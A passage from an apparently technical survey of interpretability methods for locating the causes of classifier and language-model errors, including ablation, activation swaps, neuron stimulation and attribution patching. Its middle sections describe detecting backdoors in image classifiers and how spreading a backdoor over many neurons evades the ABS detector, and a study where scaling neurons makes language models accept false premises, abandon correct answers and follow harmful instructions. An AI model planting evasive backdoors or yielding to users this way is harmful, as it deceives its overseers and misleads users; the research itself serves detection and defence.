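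They call the average loss after an ablation its loss gap, and prove that a* gives the lowest loss gap of any "total" ablation, meaning one whose replacement value carries no information about the input. Let g(a) be the average loss when the replacement is a, so that a* minimizes g. A total ablation picks its value independently of the input, perhaps at random, so its loss gap is an average of g(a) over the values it might pick. That average can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*).

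Replacing a unit's activation with zero, its average or its value on a random other input is a total ablation, so the result covers all three. Swapping in a counterfactual activation is only a "partial" ablation, because the forest picture shows the same bird and its activation may still carry information about that bird.

The case for the lowest gap rests on a distinction between two kinds of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of the information that the unit carried. "Spoofing" is the harm that the replacement value does by supplying false information. Li and Janson give the example of a network that tells two inputs apart using a single component. If the component's information disappears, the network should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the network is certain of the wrong answer and the loss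 is infinite. All total ablations delete the same information, so any loss above the optimal gap comes from spoofing. (Some spoofing can remain even at a*, since there may be no value that the later layers read as "no information".)

They measured the difference in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences where it must identify which of two people received something. They ablated each of the model's 156 components separately.

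| Replacement | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other input | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual input | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing came from the value zero itself rather than from the missing information. Zeroing and swapping also rank the components' importance differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.590. These figures come from a language model on a task it does well, so they can't be applied to an image classifier's errors.

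Optimal ablation has a further limitation for studying errors, because its loss compares the altered network with the original network and not with the correct label. The search therefore favors constants that preserve the original network's mistakes as well as its correct outputs. A large gap means that some of the network's behavior depends on the unit, but that behavior may or may not include the error in question. Li and Janson show that if later layers are linear and the loss is squared distance, the optimal constant is the unit's average activation. If the loss is the squared change in the margin, u1's optimal constant is therefore 1.2, and the network still classifies the landbird as a "waterbird".

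The loss can use the correct labels, but this is risky on a set of failures. If the set contains only landbirds over water, lowering u1 always reduces the loss. A value of −10 gives a margin of +16.5, although no picture could produce that value. The search would have turned u1 into a constant that pushes every prediction toward "landbird". The set needs both classes, over both backgrounds, for the optimum to be meaningful.

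### States that later layers never met in training

Changing one unit can create a combination of activations that no picture produces. Suppose an earlier layer has one unit for water and another for reflections, and their activations are always equal, at 2.0 over the lake and 0.2 in the forest. A later unit computes max(0, reflections − water), so it outputs zero on every natural picture.

Setting the water unit to zero in the lake run gives this later unit an activation of 2.0. If the later unit has a positive weight to "landbird", the label may become correct through a pathway that is never active on real pictures. Using the water unit's average, 1.2, reduces the later unit's activation to 0.8. The forest value is normal for the water unit on its own, but it gives the later unit an activation of 1.8. A random picture's value can give any activation from zero upwards. The later unit stays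 inactive only if the investigator swaps water and reflections together.

Swapping in a counterfactual's activations can push a network's activations outside their natural distribution, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the common claim that swaps avoid this problem, and prefers them for that reason to zero or the average, which can cause it. Suppose that the activations of two units, over all pictures of a class, fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one picture lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Copying the first unit's activation from the first picture into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box whose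 sides line up with the units' axes, because such a box already contains every combination of the units' activations.

Li and Janson reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's activation almost exactly, so nearly any change to one neuron produces an unnatural combination. They don't think this is harmful in itself, because later layers may ignore the difference, in which case the ablation is still valid. A natural activation can also spoof the network by making one input look like another.

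Grant and colleagues also show how the harmful case can mislead. They built a small network with two classes, A and B, and two inputs for each. They added the average difference between the classes to the activations for class B, which changed both decisions to A, as intended. But for one of the two inputs, the whole effect came through a unit that was inactive on all four natural inputs. When they moved the altered activations back into class A's natural range, the decision no longer changed. When they extended the network with a third class, the same intervention produced the expected label in some contexts and the third class in others.

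The optimal constant reduces this kind of damage when the damage raises the loss, but cannot rule it out, because a silent pathway may happen to reproduce the original output. One solution is to change the network instead of the value by training with dropout, which sets random units to zero at each step so that the later layers learn to work with zeros. Li and Janson note that dropout also tends to make the network spread the same work over many units, which makes responsibility harder to locate. It doesn't help with a network already trained without it.

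The effect of the replacement value varies. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated randomly chosen neurons in a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and passes information between them. Setting half of its attention neurons to zero or to their average values reduced ImageNet accuracy from 80.32% to 48.65%, and setting them to their most common values reduced it to 47.72%. These three results are statistically indistinguishable. Using activations from images of random pixels reduced accuracy further, to 39.29%.

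Replacing activations with zero and with their average probably gives similar results here because most of these neurons have activations spread evenly around zero. That isn't true of a unit like u1, whose activation never goes below zero. The random-pixel result is also little evidence of what would happen with values from other photographs. And since the researchers removed many neurons at once, their figures measure total damage and don't show whether the ranking of individual neurons would change with the replacement value.

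Language-model studies disagree about which replacement value works best. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single ablations identify GPT-2-small's backup components, which take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, replacing activations with zero scored 0.603, with a random value 0.691, and with the average 0.753. But *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that the average gave more variable results than zero in models that score chatbot answers, so it used zero.

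When an error seems to come from the background, the counterfactual's value is the most suitable replacement. Repeating the test with other values shows how much the result depends on that choice. Replacing u1's activation with the forest value, zero or the average raises the margin by 2.7, 3.0 or 1.2, respectively. All three results indicate that u1 pushes towards the wrong label, though using the average doesn't correct the error.

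Investigators can also check whether an altered activation is unusual. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for language-model research that records each component's normal activations. It flags a replacement more than two standard deviations from their centre, after allowing for correlations. If a flagged replacement changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference between the two inputs, the library marks the effect as possibly spurious.

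This check is crude. In a component with 100 dimensions, ordinary activations are typically at a distance of about 10 from the centre by this measure, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them. For a single unit, the check can be too lenient. For example, the standard deviation of u1 is about 1, so even zero passes. Checking units separately would also miss the mismatch between water and reflections. Moreover, a large effect is what we would expect from a real cause. Grant and colleagues suggest checking more directly by looking for later units that switch on only after the intervention.

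### Choosing the layer

The effect of a swap also depends on the layer where it is made. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts objects. In the middle layers, copying one object's activation from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the count from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1.

*Inference Dynamics* systematically tests activation swaps at different depths for background and object cues. For each matched pair, the researchers found the positions in a layer that correspond to the part of the picture containing the cue. They replaced all the activations at those positions with those from the cue-free picture, left the rest of the layer unchanged and finished the run. They did this separately at 17 points in ResNet-50 and 13 in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer.

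They scored each swap by the share of the cue's effect that it undid:

W = (original logit − logit after the swap) / (original logit − logit on the cue-free picture).

All three logits are for the class the network predicted on the original picture. A score of 1 means the swap had the same effect as removing the cue from the picture, and 0 means it had no effect. To keep the denominator away from zero, they used only pairs where removing the cue lowered the logit by at least 0.5. They described the cue as "locked in" when W stayed at or below 0.20 for three consecutive layers.

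| Dataset | Network | Pairs that locked in | Median depth (middle half of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) |

Depth runs from 0 at the first point to 1 at the last, so 0.57 in ViT-B/16 is around the seventh of its 12 blocks. Beyond that depth, for most pairs, replacing the activations at the lake's original positions no longer undid much of the lake's effect, because the information had moved. Among pairs where the difference between the two runs spread beyond the cue's original positions and the swap stopped working, the spread came first in 80% to 89%.

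The exact lock-in depth depends partly on the experimenter's choices. Swapping a wider region delayed lock-in but didn't eliminate it, and swaps at unrelated positions didn't reproduce the pattern. The researchers also built a second cue-free version of each picture with a different background. Over 2,312 pairs, the pictures' ranking by lock-in depth was similar with either version (a correlation of 0.79), but the depth itself differed by more than a tenth of the network in about 40% of pairs.

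ViT-B/16's design causes some loss of control because the network gathers information for its decision in the class token, an extra position that matches no part of the picture, and the researchers never swapped it. At the last layer, swapping the other positions cannot change the output. ResNet-50 has no such token and averages over all positions before computing the logits. If lock-in lasts to the end in ResNet-50, most of the background's effect must be in the positions that cover the bird, which makes the ResNet-50 result more informative than the ViT-B/16 result.

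Each swap in these experiments replaces every filter's output at the chosen positions in the picture, rather than the output of a single neuron. The results can therefore suggest how deep in the network to search, but not which filter causes the error. A failed swap late in the network doesn't rule out a filter either. The water filter may still carry the signal at the bird's positions, and swapping its whole output map could reveal this. The effect is still reversible after lock-in, since replacing an entire layer with its forest activations always reproduces the forest output.

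The measure also tracks the predicted class's logit instead of the margin, which is what a study of errors needs. It would therefore miss a background that lowers the "landbird" logit while leaving the "waterbird" logit unchanged. And the pairs include pictures that the network classifies correctly.

The researchers turned the finding into a correction method called Evidence Reset. One small network takes the picture and an outline of the cue as input, and selects either a layer before the expected lock-in or no correction. If a layer is selected, a second network replaces that layer's activations at the cue's positions with an estimate of what they would be without the cue, based on the surrounding activations. The classifier's weights don't change, and the method needs no counterfactual picture after training. It does need the outline, so the user must already know which cue to suspect.

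The table shows accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of class and cue, averaged over the two classifiers.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Reset at the best single layer for all pictures | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |
| Reset at the layer chosen from the actual swaps | 94.8% | 79.1% |

Overall accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. Most of the gain came from resetting the cue's positions at one well-chosen layer. Choosing the layer separately for each picture added 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars.

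To show that lock-in matters, the researchers also tried the reset at every layer. The best layer came before lock-in for 83% to 91% of the pictures that had locked in, and worst-group accuracy was 6.1 to 8.6 points higher with the best reset before lock-in than with the best one after it. This comparison is biased towards earlier layers, because lock-in happens at around 0.6 of the depth, which puts more than half of the layers before it, and because the researchers had trained the reset network on each picture only at a layer before its lock-in.

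## Turning units up and finding the smallest correcting change

A classifier can make an error because one signal is too strong or another is too weak. The landbird over the lake has a margin of −1.5. Lowering the water-texture unit u1 by more than 1.0 corrects the label, because each point of u1 subtracts 1.5 from the margin. Raising the perching-shape unit u3 by more than 0.75 also corrects it, because each point of u3 adds 2.

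Setting units to zero reveals only errors caused by units that are too active. Zeroing u3 lowers the margin to −3.5, so an investigator who ran only this test would conclude that u3 helps the correct class. They would miss an error caused by u3 being much weaker than usual, as when a branch hides half the bird. Replacing u3 with its average could reveal this weakness, but only if the average is above 1.75. Excitation tests for it directly by raising the unit's activation and checking whether the label changes.

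Whether this error is an excess or a shortage depends on what we compare the picture with. Moving the bird to the forest lowers u1 by 1.8 and raises the margin by a further 0.3 through other units. If all of that 0.3 comes from u3, then u3 rises by only 0.15, so compared with the forest picture the error is mostly an excess of water. But suppose we have a clearer photograph of the same bird on the same lake, with u3 at 2.0 and a margin of +0.5. Compared with that photograph, the error is a shortage of perching shape.

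### Stimulation curves

Raising a unit to a single value shows little about how strong the push has to be. Sweeping the unit through many values, with the others held fixed, gives a curve. For the lake picture, the margins are:

| Unit varied | Set to 0 | Set to 1 | Set to 2 | Set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 (water texture) | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| u2 (long bill) | −1.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
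| u3 (perching shape) | −3.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| u4 (any bird) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

These curves are straight because the units feed directly into the logits. The curve for a unit in an earlier layer can bend wherever a later unit switches on or off, so it may rise and then fall.

*ABS* (Liu, Lee et al., 2019) used such curves to search for backdoors. A backdoor is a planted fault that makes the network predict a class the attacker chose when a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on other pictures. ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the practice of applying electric current to part of a living brain and observing the response.

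The method runs the network on a clean picture and records every activation. It then varies one neuron's activation, holds the rest of the layer at the recorded values, recomputes the later layers and plots the logit of every class. With ReLU activations, each curve consists of straight pieces, so one can calculate it exactly, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The exact calculation took hours on a large network. Liu and colleagues therefore sample points along the curve and add more wherever three neighbouring points don't lie on a straight line, to avoid missing a narrow peak.

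For each neuron n and class c, they calculate

lift(n, c) = the smallest value, over clean pictures of other classes, of (peak logit of c on the curve − original logit of c).

The neuron's score is its largest lift minus its second largest. Taking the smallest value over pictures removes neurons that raise a class only in some contexts, since a backdoor should work on any picture. Subtracting the second-largest lift removes neurons that raise several classes at once. For example, the any-bird unit u4 would score zero because it raises both logits equally.

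A high score is not enough to show a backdoor. The curves for u1 and u3 never level off, so raising either unit far enough makes the classifier assign that unit's preferred class to any picture. Liu and colleagues therefore check whether an actual input could produce the activation. For each of the ten highest-scoring neurons, they search for a small patch that raises the neuron while leaving the rest of its layer nearly unchanged. The search usually fails for ordinary neurons, because they respond to the same parts of a picture as their neighbours. If they find such a patch, they paste it onto held-out clean pictures and count how many change to the suspected class.

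They tested the method on 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without, using one clean picture per class. For nearly all the backdoored networks, the best patch changed the classification of at least 90% of the pictures, and the lowest rate was 77%. In one type of network trained on CIFAR-10, the patches increased the activation of the confirmed neurons by about 102 times its original value, compared with 7.6 times for the rejected candidates.

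Clean networks usually scored much lower, but the highest score reached 80% in two types of CIFAR-10 network. Some of the high scores came from patches that looked like antlers and made the networks classify other pictures as deer. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so these networks had learned a feature strong enough to override everything else in a picture, though nobody had planted it. This matters for studying ordinary errors, because a branch that looks like an antler could cause a natural mistake. However, the curve and the patch together can't distinguish a planted fault from a strong legitimate feature.

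The method also assumes that raising one neuron is enough to produce the backdoor's effect. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran the released code, which scores a network by the share of pictures whose classification a patch changes and reports a backdoor when the score is above 88%. They planted backdoors by adding the trigger to some of the training pictures and relabelling them. When 11% of the training pictures had the trigger, the backdoors worked more than 99% of the time, but the scores stayed below the threshold and were close to those of clean networks.

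In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues put triggers in half the training pictures but kept every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean network. The backdoor still worked at least 99.78% of the time. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the detection score was 0.218, compared with 0.212 for the clean version. Their explanation is that both training methods spread the backdoor over many neurons, so no single neuron can trigger it. They did not measure this spread directly, but it would explain both failures.

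These results are hard to reconcile with the original ones, which included networks with triggers in as few as 1% of training pictures. Liu and colleagues gave one score for each group of three networks, trained with triggers in 1%, 9% and 50% of pictures, and Qiu and colleagues could match those scores only in their best case. Either way, a flat stimulation curve does not show that a neuron is uninvolved in an error, because the neuron may act only together with others. Sweeping groups of neurons would address this, but there are far more groups than neurons, and even the single-neuron analysis requires computation proportional to the number of neurons, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out.

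### "Excitable" neurons

Other work looks for neurons that make the network sensitive to small disturbances. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) call these neurons "excitable" in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*. Their method, DeepSensor, slightly perturbs the image, measures the change in the loss, and divides that change among the neurons. It never raises a neuron's activation directly.

The division uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. Let ΔL(s) be the change in loss when only the neurons in group s are working and all others are set to zero. The score of neuron n is

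ψ(n) = Σ w(s) · [ΔL(s) − ΔL(s without n)],

where the sum runs over every group s that contains n. With N neurons in total and |s| in the group, the weight is w(s) = (|s| − 1)! (N − |s|)! / N!. This averages the neuron's contribution over every order in which one could switch the neurons on. A neuron is excitable if ψ(n) is above 0.5. The average covers cases where other neurons are off, so it can detect a neuron whose effect appears only when its substitutes are missing.

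DeepSensor then searches for perturbations that make as many neurons as possible excitable, and tests the network on the resulting pictures. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, it found 18,025 errors, compared with 17,384 for the best of three earlier methods. The gap was proportionally much larger for a network trained on handwritten digits, 10% of them deliberately corrupted and mislabelled. There, DeepSensor found 757 errors and the next best method found 204.

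The score helps to generate errors, but it is weaker evidence about which neurons cause them. It is calculated from the change in the loss, so a picture that raises the loss more has more change to divide among the neurons. It isn't surprising, then, that misclassified pictures have more excitable neurons. Jin and colleagues studied deliberately perturbed pictures and left natural misclassifications to future work.

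The scores are also puzzlingly large. In one example, 37% of the 12,426 neurons in a VGG16 network became excitable, so about 4,600 neurons had scores above 0.5, totaling more than 2,300. Shapley values must sum to the total effect being divided, but even a network that gives the correct class a probability of one in a million has a loss of only about 14. Either negative scores from other neurons canceled almost all of the positive total or, more probably, the researchers rescaled the values, which would make 0.5 a relative threshold.

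An exact calculation is also impossible for most networks. Even the smallest network in the study, with 52 neurons, has about 4.5 quadrillion possible groups of neurons, so the scores used in practice have to be approximations.

### Solving for the smallest change

When we sweep each unit separately, we treat excess and shortage as separate questions. We can instead let all the units change at once and find the smallest combined change that corrects the label. Which change is smallest depends on how we measure size.

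For the lake picture, let the changes to the four units be d1 to d4. The margin reaches zero when

−1.5·d1 − 1·d2 + 2·d3 + 0·d4 = 1.5.

One common measure of size is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Because of the squaring, one large change adds more to the norm than several small ones with the same total, so the smallest correcting change is spread over the units in proportion to their effect on the margin. The four effects are (−1.5, −1, 2, 0), and their squares add up to 7.25. Multiplying each effect by 1.5/7.25 gives the change (−0.31, −0.21, +0.41, 0).

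The L1 norm instead adds up the absolute changes. Every point of change then costs the same, so it is cheapest to put the whole change on the unit with the most effect per point. That unit is u3, which needs to rise by 0.75. (Both solutions bring the margin to exactly zero, so correcting the label takes very slightly more.)

| Rule | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
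| Smallest L2 change | −0.31 | −0.21 | +0.41 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Smallest L1 change | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Smallest L1 change within the lake-to-forest range | −0.80 | 0 | +0.15 | 0 | 0.95 |

Every row uses the same network and picture, but the unit that gets most of the blame depends on the rule. In the third row, no unit may move further than it does between the lake and forest pictures. This lets u3 move by only 0.15, so u1 has to supply the rest of the change. With these limits, the result again points to the water unit, which the activation swap also identified.

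The L1 answer also depends on the scale of each unit, which is partly arbitrary. Suppose we halve the weights and constant that feed u1, so that its activation is 1.0 instead of 2.0, and double its outgoing weight to 3. The network computes the same function, but the smallest correction is now to lower u1 by 0.5 and leave u3 unchanged. Dividing each change by the unit's usual variation across pictures removes this problem.

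Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, built a method for locating faulty neurons on this idea. It works on the features that enter the final, linear layer of the classifier. For each misclassified picture x with correct label y, it starts with a vector ω of zeros, one for each feature, and adjusts ω to minimise

CE( h(f(x) + ω), y ) + 0.1·‖ω‖₁ + 0.01·‖ω‖₂.

Here f(x) is the vector of features, h is the final layer, and CE is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the probability of the correct label rises. The other two terms are the L1 and L2 penalties. The L1 penalty has ten times the weight, so the solution should change only a few features.

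A positive value in ω means that the neuron's feature was "insufficient" for the correct class, and a negative value means that it was "excessive". Ju and colleagues repeat the procedure for every mistake in a class, take the five top-ranked neurons each time, and calculate the share of mistakes in which each neuron appears. They then inspect neurons that appear in at least 3% of the mistakes.

One method interprets a neuron by generating images that raise both its activation and the logit of a chosen class, using CLIP to keep the images recognisable. One neuron in a ResNet-18 responded to long diagonal lines, round holes or animal faces, depending on the class. A person then decides which neurons look unrelated to the class. For the Waterbirds dataset, the researchers looked at images for 30 of the 2,048 neurons and chose six that showed water or forest. Retraining the final layer using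 these choices brought some gains for the weakest classes. The initial list of neurons, however, came from ω.

Applying the loss to our landbird shows how that list arises. The loss is lowest when u3 rises by about 2.2 and nothing else changes. This is almost three times the smallest correcting change, because the cross-entropy keeps falling after the label becomes correct. The probability of "landbird" goes from 18% to about 94%. (Elastic-net regularisation, on which Ju and colleagues based the two penalties, normally squares the L2 term. That would lower u1 by about 0.2 as well and raise u3 by 1.9.)

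With two classes, this method has a more serious problem because it ranks the units the same way for every mistake in the class. The picture affects the loss only through its starting margin, and the final layer's weights determine how much each unit can help.

In the earlier example of the landbird in the forest, the water unit u1 is at zero, and raising the long-bill unit u2 from 0.5 to 2.5 caused the error. The margin is −0.5. The smallest L1 correction is again to raise u3, this time by 0.25, although only u2 had changed. The L2 solution lowers u1 from zero to −0.10, which a ReLU unit cannot reach, and so would label an inactive unit "excessive".

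With many classes, the ranking can vary from picture to picture because it depends on which wrong classes are competing. The count can then show which neurons best separate the correct class from the ones the network confuses it with. But the method never compares a neuron's activation with its usual value, so "excessive" means only that lowering the activation would help. The 3% threshold also means little when a class has few errors, because with 33 or fewer, a neuron passes if it appears once.

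The list is useful despite these limits. A neuron that can correct many mistakes with small changes is a good candidate for further tests, and Ju and colleagues present their method as a debugging aid that still needs a person. The solution ω shows where the decision is easiest to change, and an activation swap can then test whether the picture's misleading feature acted through that neuron.

### Scaling neurons in language models

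Recent work on language models has used excitation to study neurons associated with false or inappropriate answers. In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict whether it would hallucinate (give a plausible but false answer). They found these neurons by training a simple classifier on each neuron's contribution to correct and incorrect answers.

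That result is a correlation, so they next multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in six models. They measured four kinds of undue compliance: accepting a false premise, believing misleading text, abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and following harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor, and on average it rose faster in the three smaller models (a slope of about 3.03) than in the three larger ones (2.40).

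The rise was not always steady. When users challenged correct answers, the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, gave in more often as the factor first grew, then less often as it grew further. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes the model's internal features outside their normal distribution. If so, the results at high factors are weaker evidence about what the neurons do in ordinary use.

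The paper compares the selected neurons with an equal number of random ones when predicting hallucinations, but it describes no such comparison for the scaling experiment. We therefore can't tell how much compliance would change after tripling the same number of other, equally active neurons. The gradual rise in compliance across several models makes mere damage a less likely explanation, but scaling random neurons would have tested this directly.

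Arora, Wu and colleagues ran a more selective test in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026). They studied how the model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For this question, they first narrowed the search to 257 neurons with an attribution method, then sorted 23 of them into six clusters according to descriptions of what each neuron responds to.

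They then multiplied the activations in each cluster by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six clusters, some factor changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the cluster's supposed role. The exception was the "state" cluster. Suppressing the "Texas" cluster, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. The researchers picked one factor for each cluster and showed the results for a single question, so this part is more an illustration than a measurement.

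The single-neuron test scaled the neuron with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" cluster from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 on 50 questions. It recorded the probability of the capital, the state and the original city at each step. Changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions.

In the resulting error, the model still gets as far as Texas but doesn't take the last step to Austin. General damage would be more likely to produce unrelated words, so the neuron seems to supply a signal that the correct answer needs, and too little of that signal can cause this kind of mistake. But the model normally answers "Austin" here, so the experiment only shows how one could create the error. To explain a natural mistake, one would need to find questions where the unaltered model wrongly names the state, then test whether raising the neuron's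 activation makes it name the capital instead.

Multiplying a silent unit's activation cannot switch it on, since any multiple of zero is zero. A neuron that caused an error by failing to respond would therefore appear to have no effect at any scaling factor. To test such a neuron, one has to set its activation to a chosen value or copy it from a counterfactual input.

### When a push can force any answer

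The main objection to excitation is that changing many units enough can make a network predict any class. Suppose the final layer has 2,048 units, and each one's weights to two classes differ by 0.05 in either direction. Moving every unit by 0.1 in the direction that favours the chosen class shifts the margin between the two classes by 2,048 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 10. No unit has moved far, but the shift would reverse most decisions. The same method could make the network predict any other class in the list for the landbird image, so getting "landbird" explains nothing about the original error.

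The objection is correct, and the antler patches show that even realistic inputs can force a label. But it applies less to a small change in one unit than to an optimised change in thousands of units. Several precautions help to distinguish the two.

First, the investigator can keep each unit within the values it takes on real pictures, and preferably within the range between the two pictures of a matched pair. This limit rules out solutions like raising u3 to 20, and in the table it changed which unit was held most responsible for the error. Values that are normal individually may still be abnormal in combination, as with the water and reflection units.

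It also helps to increase the dose gradually and record where the label changes. The classifier labels the lake picture "landbird" once u1 has moved 56% of the way to its forest value. To correct the label, u3 alone would have to rise by five times as much as it does in the forest. So only u1 corrects the error at a dose that the change of background produces. A curve that reverses direction at high doses, as Gemma-3-4B's did, suggests that the strongest settings no longer test the normal mechanism.

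A control should change the same number of units by the same amount. In the example with 2,048 units, moving each one by 0.1 in a random direction typically shifts the margin by only about 0.2, compared with 10 for the chosen directions. This control can rule out general disruption but not the objection, because any direction calculated from the weights will shift the margin more than a random one. A stricter control is to run the same search for a class unrelated to the picture. If reaching "teapot" takes no larger a change than reaching "landbird", the selected units are weak evidence of why the network got the bird wrong.

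The push should also not change decisions that are already correct. Consider a waterbird over land with activations of 0.2, 1.5, 0.5 and 4.0. The network labels it correctly, with a "waterbird" logit of 5.8 and a "landbird" logit of 5.0. Raising u3 by 0.8, which is enough to correct the landbird over the lake, raises this bird's "landbird" logit to 6.6 and creates a new error. Lowering u1 to zero, its minimum, reduces the "waterbird" logit only to 5.5, so the label stays correct.

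## Scoring thousands of units at once

Swapping or switching off one unit on one picture takes one run of the network, called a forward pass. The bird example takes four passes. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) studies a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters. This network gets about a quarter of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures wrong, so testing every filter on every mistake would take roughly 280 million passes. Language models are bigger still. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations to test when a model with 70 billion parameters reads a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

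Researchers therefore use shortcuts. Some calculate how steeply the output responds to each unit and multiply that by the change in the unit's activation. Others switch off many units at once and then work out each unit's share of the effect. These methods don't all estimate the same quantity, so two of them can rank the same filters differently even when both are applied correctly.

### One gradient for every unit

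Attribution patching estimates the effect of an activation swap without making the swap. For the landbird over the lake, the estimate for a unit is

(activation on the forest picture − activation on the lake picture) × gradient of the margin on the lake picture.

The gradient is the rate at which the margin changes when a small change in the unit's activation passes through the later layers. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, finds this rate for every unit at once, so the whole calculation needs only two forward passes, one per picture, and one backward pass, however many units there are. A filter's score is the sum of the products over all positions in its output map.

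Each one-point increase in u1, the water-texture unit, lowers the margin by 1.5, and u1 falls by 1.8 from the lake to the forest. The estimated change in the margin is therefore −1.8 × −1.5 = 2.7, exactly what the real swap gave. The estimate is less accurate if we measure the probability of "landbird" instead of the margin.

| Output | Change per point of u1 on the lake picture | Estimated effect of the swap | True effect |
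|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1.5 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| Probability of "landbird" | −0.22 | +0.40 | +0.59 |

As the margin rises, the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is fairly flat at the starting margin of −1.5 and steeper near zero. The estimate extends the starting gradient in a straight line, so it misses the steep part. This is another reason to measure the margin rather than the probability.

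Using the margin doesn't help if the layers between the unit and the output are nonlinear. Take the extra unit v from the earlier example, which outputs max(0, 2 − foliage) and lowers the margin by 1 for each point of output. Suppose the leaf detector reads 3 on a dense forest and 0 on the lake picture. Swapping the forest reading into the lake picture switches v off and raises the margin by 2. Attribution patching predicts a rise of 3, because it treats v as linear and lets its output fall to −1 instead of stopping at 0. Swapping the lake reading into the forest picture changes the margin by −2, but the predicted change is 0, because v is already off there and a small change in foliage leaves it off.

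Kramár and colleagues found the second kind of miss in language models, where a component often feeds into a function that is flat at its current value. They also describe misses caused by cancellation. Suppose a unit raises the output by 10 along one path and lowers it by 9 along another, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate of the decrease is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.1, and an influential unit drops far down the list.

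They fixed the flat-region problem for attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between positions, by recalculating the attention step exactly and using gradients only after it. To deal with cancellation, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates, which requires one extra backward pass per layer. But averaging sizes discards the signs, which are needed in a study of errors to distinguish units that push towards the wrong label from units that push against it.

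Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter. They rank the units by estimated effect, then make real swaps from the top of the list down. This catches units whose effects were overestimated. To look for units whose effects were underestimated, they swap random groups of the remaining units and use the results to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

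### How far off the estimates are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated effects with those measured by real swaps in language models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects across 14 combinations of model and task. In the five combinations where the two inputs differed only by a swapped name, the closest cases to a matched pair of pictures, it was between 15% and 22%.

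They trace the error to curvature. Let δ be the change in a component's activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. Then

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

and attribution patching keeps only the first term. An extra backward pass gives the second. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score, which warns of a bad estimate before anyone makes a swap. In one model, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

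Adding the second term can also overshoot. In our probability example, it raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.75, but the true value is 0.59. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives about 0.60. The same thing happened in Pythia-410M, a small language model, where one correction raised the error from 22% to 47% and five steps lowered it to 18%. On questions about facts, even five steps removed little of the error in most models.

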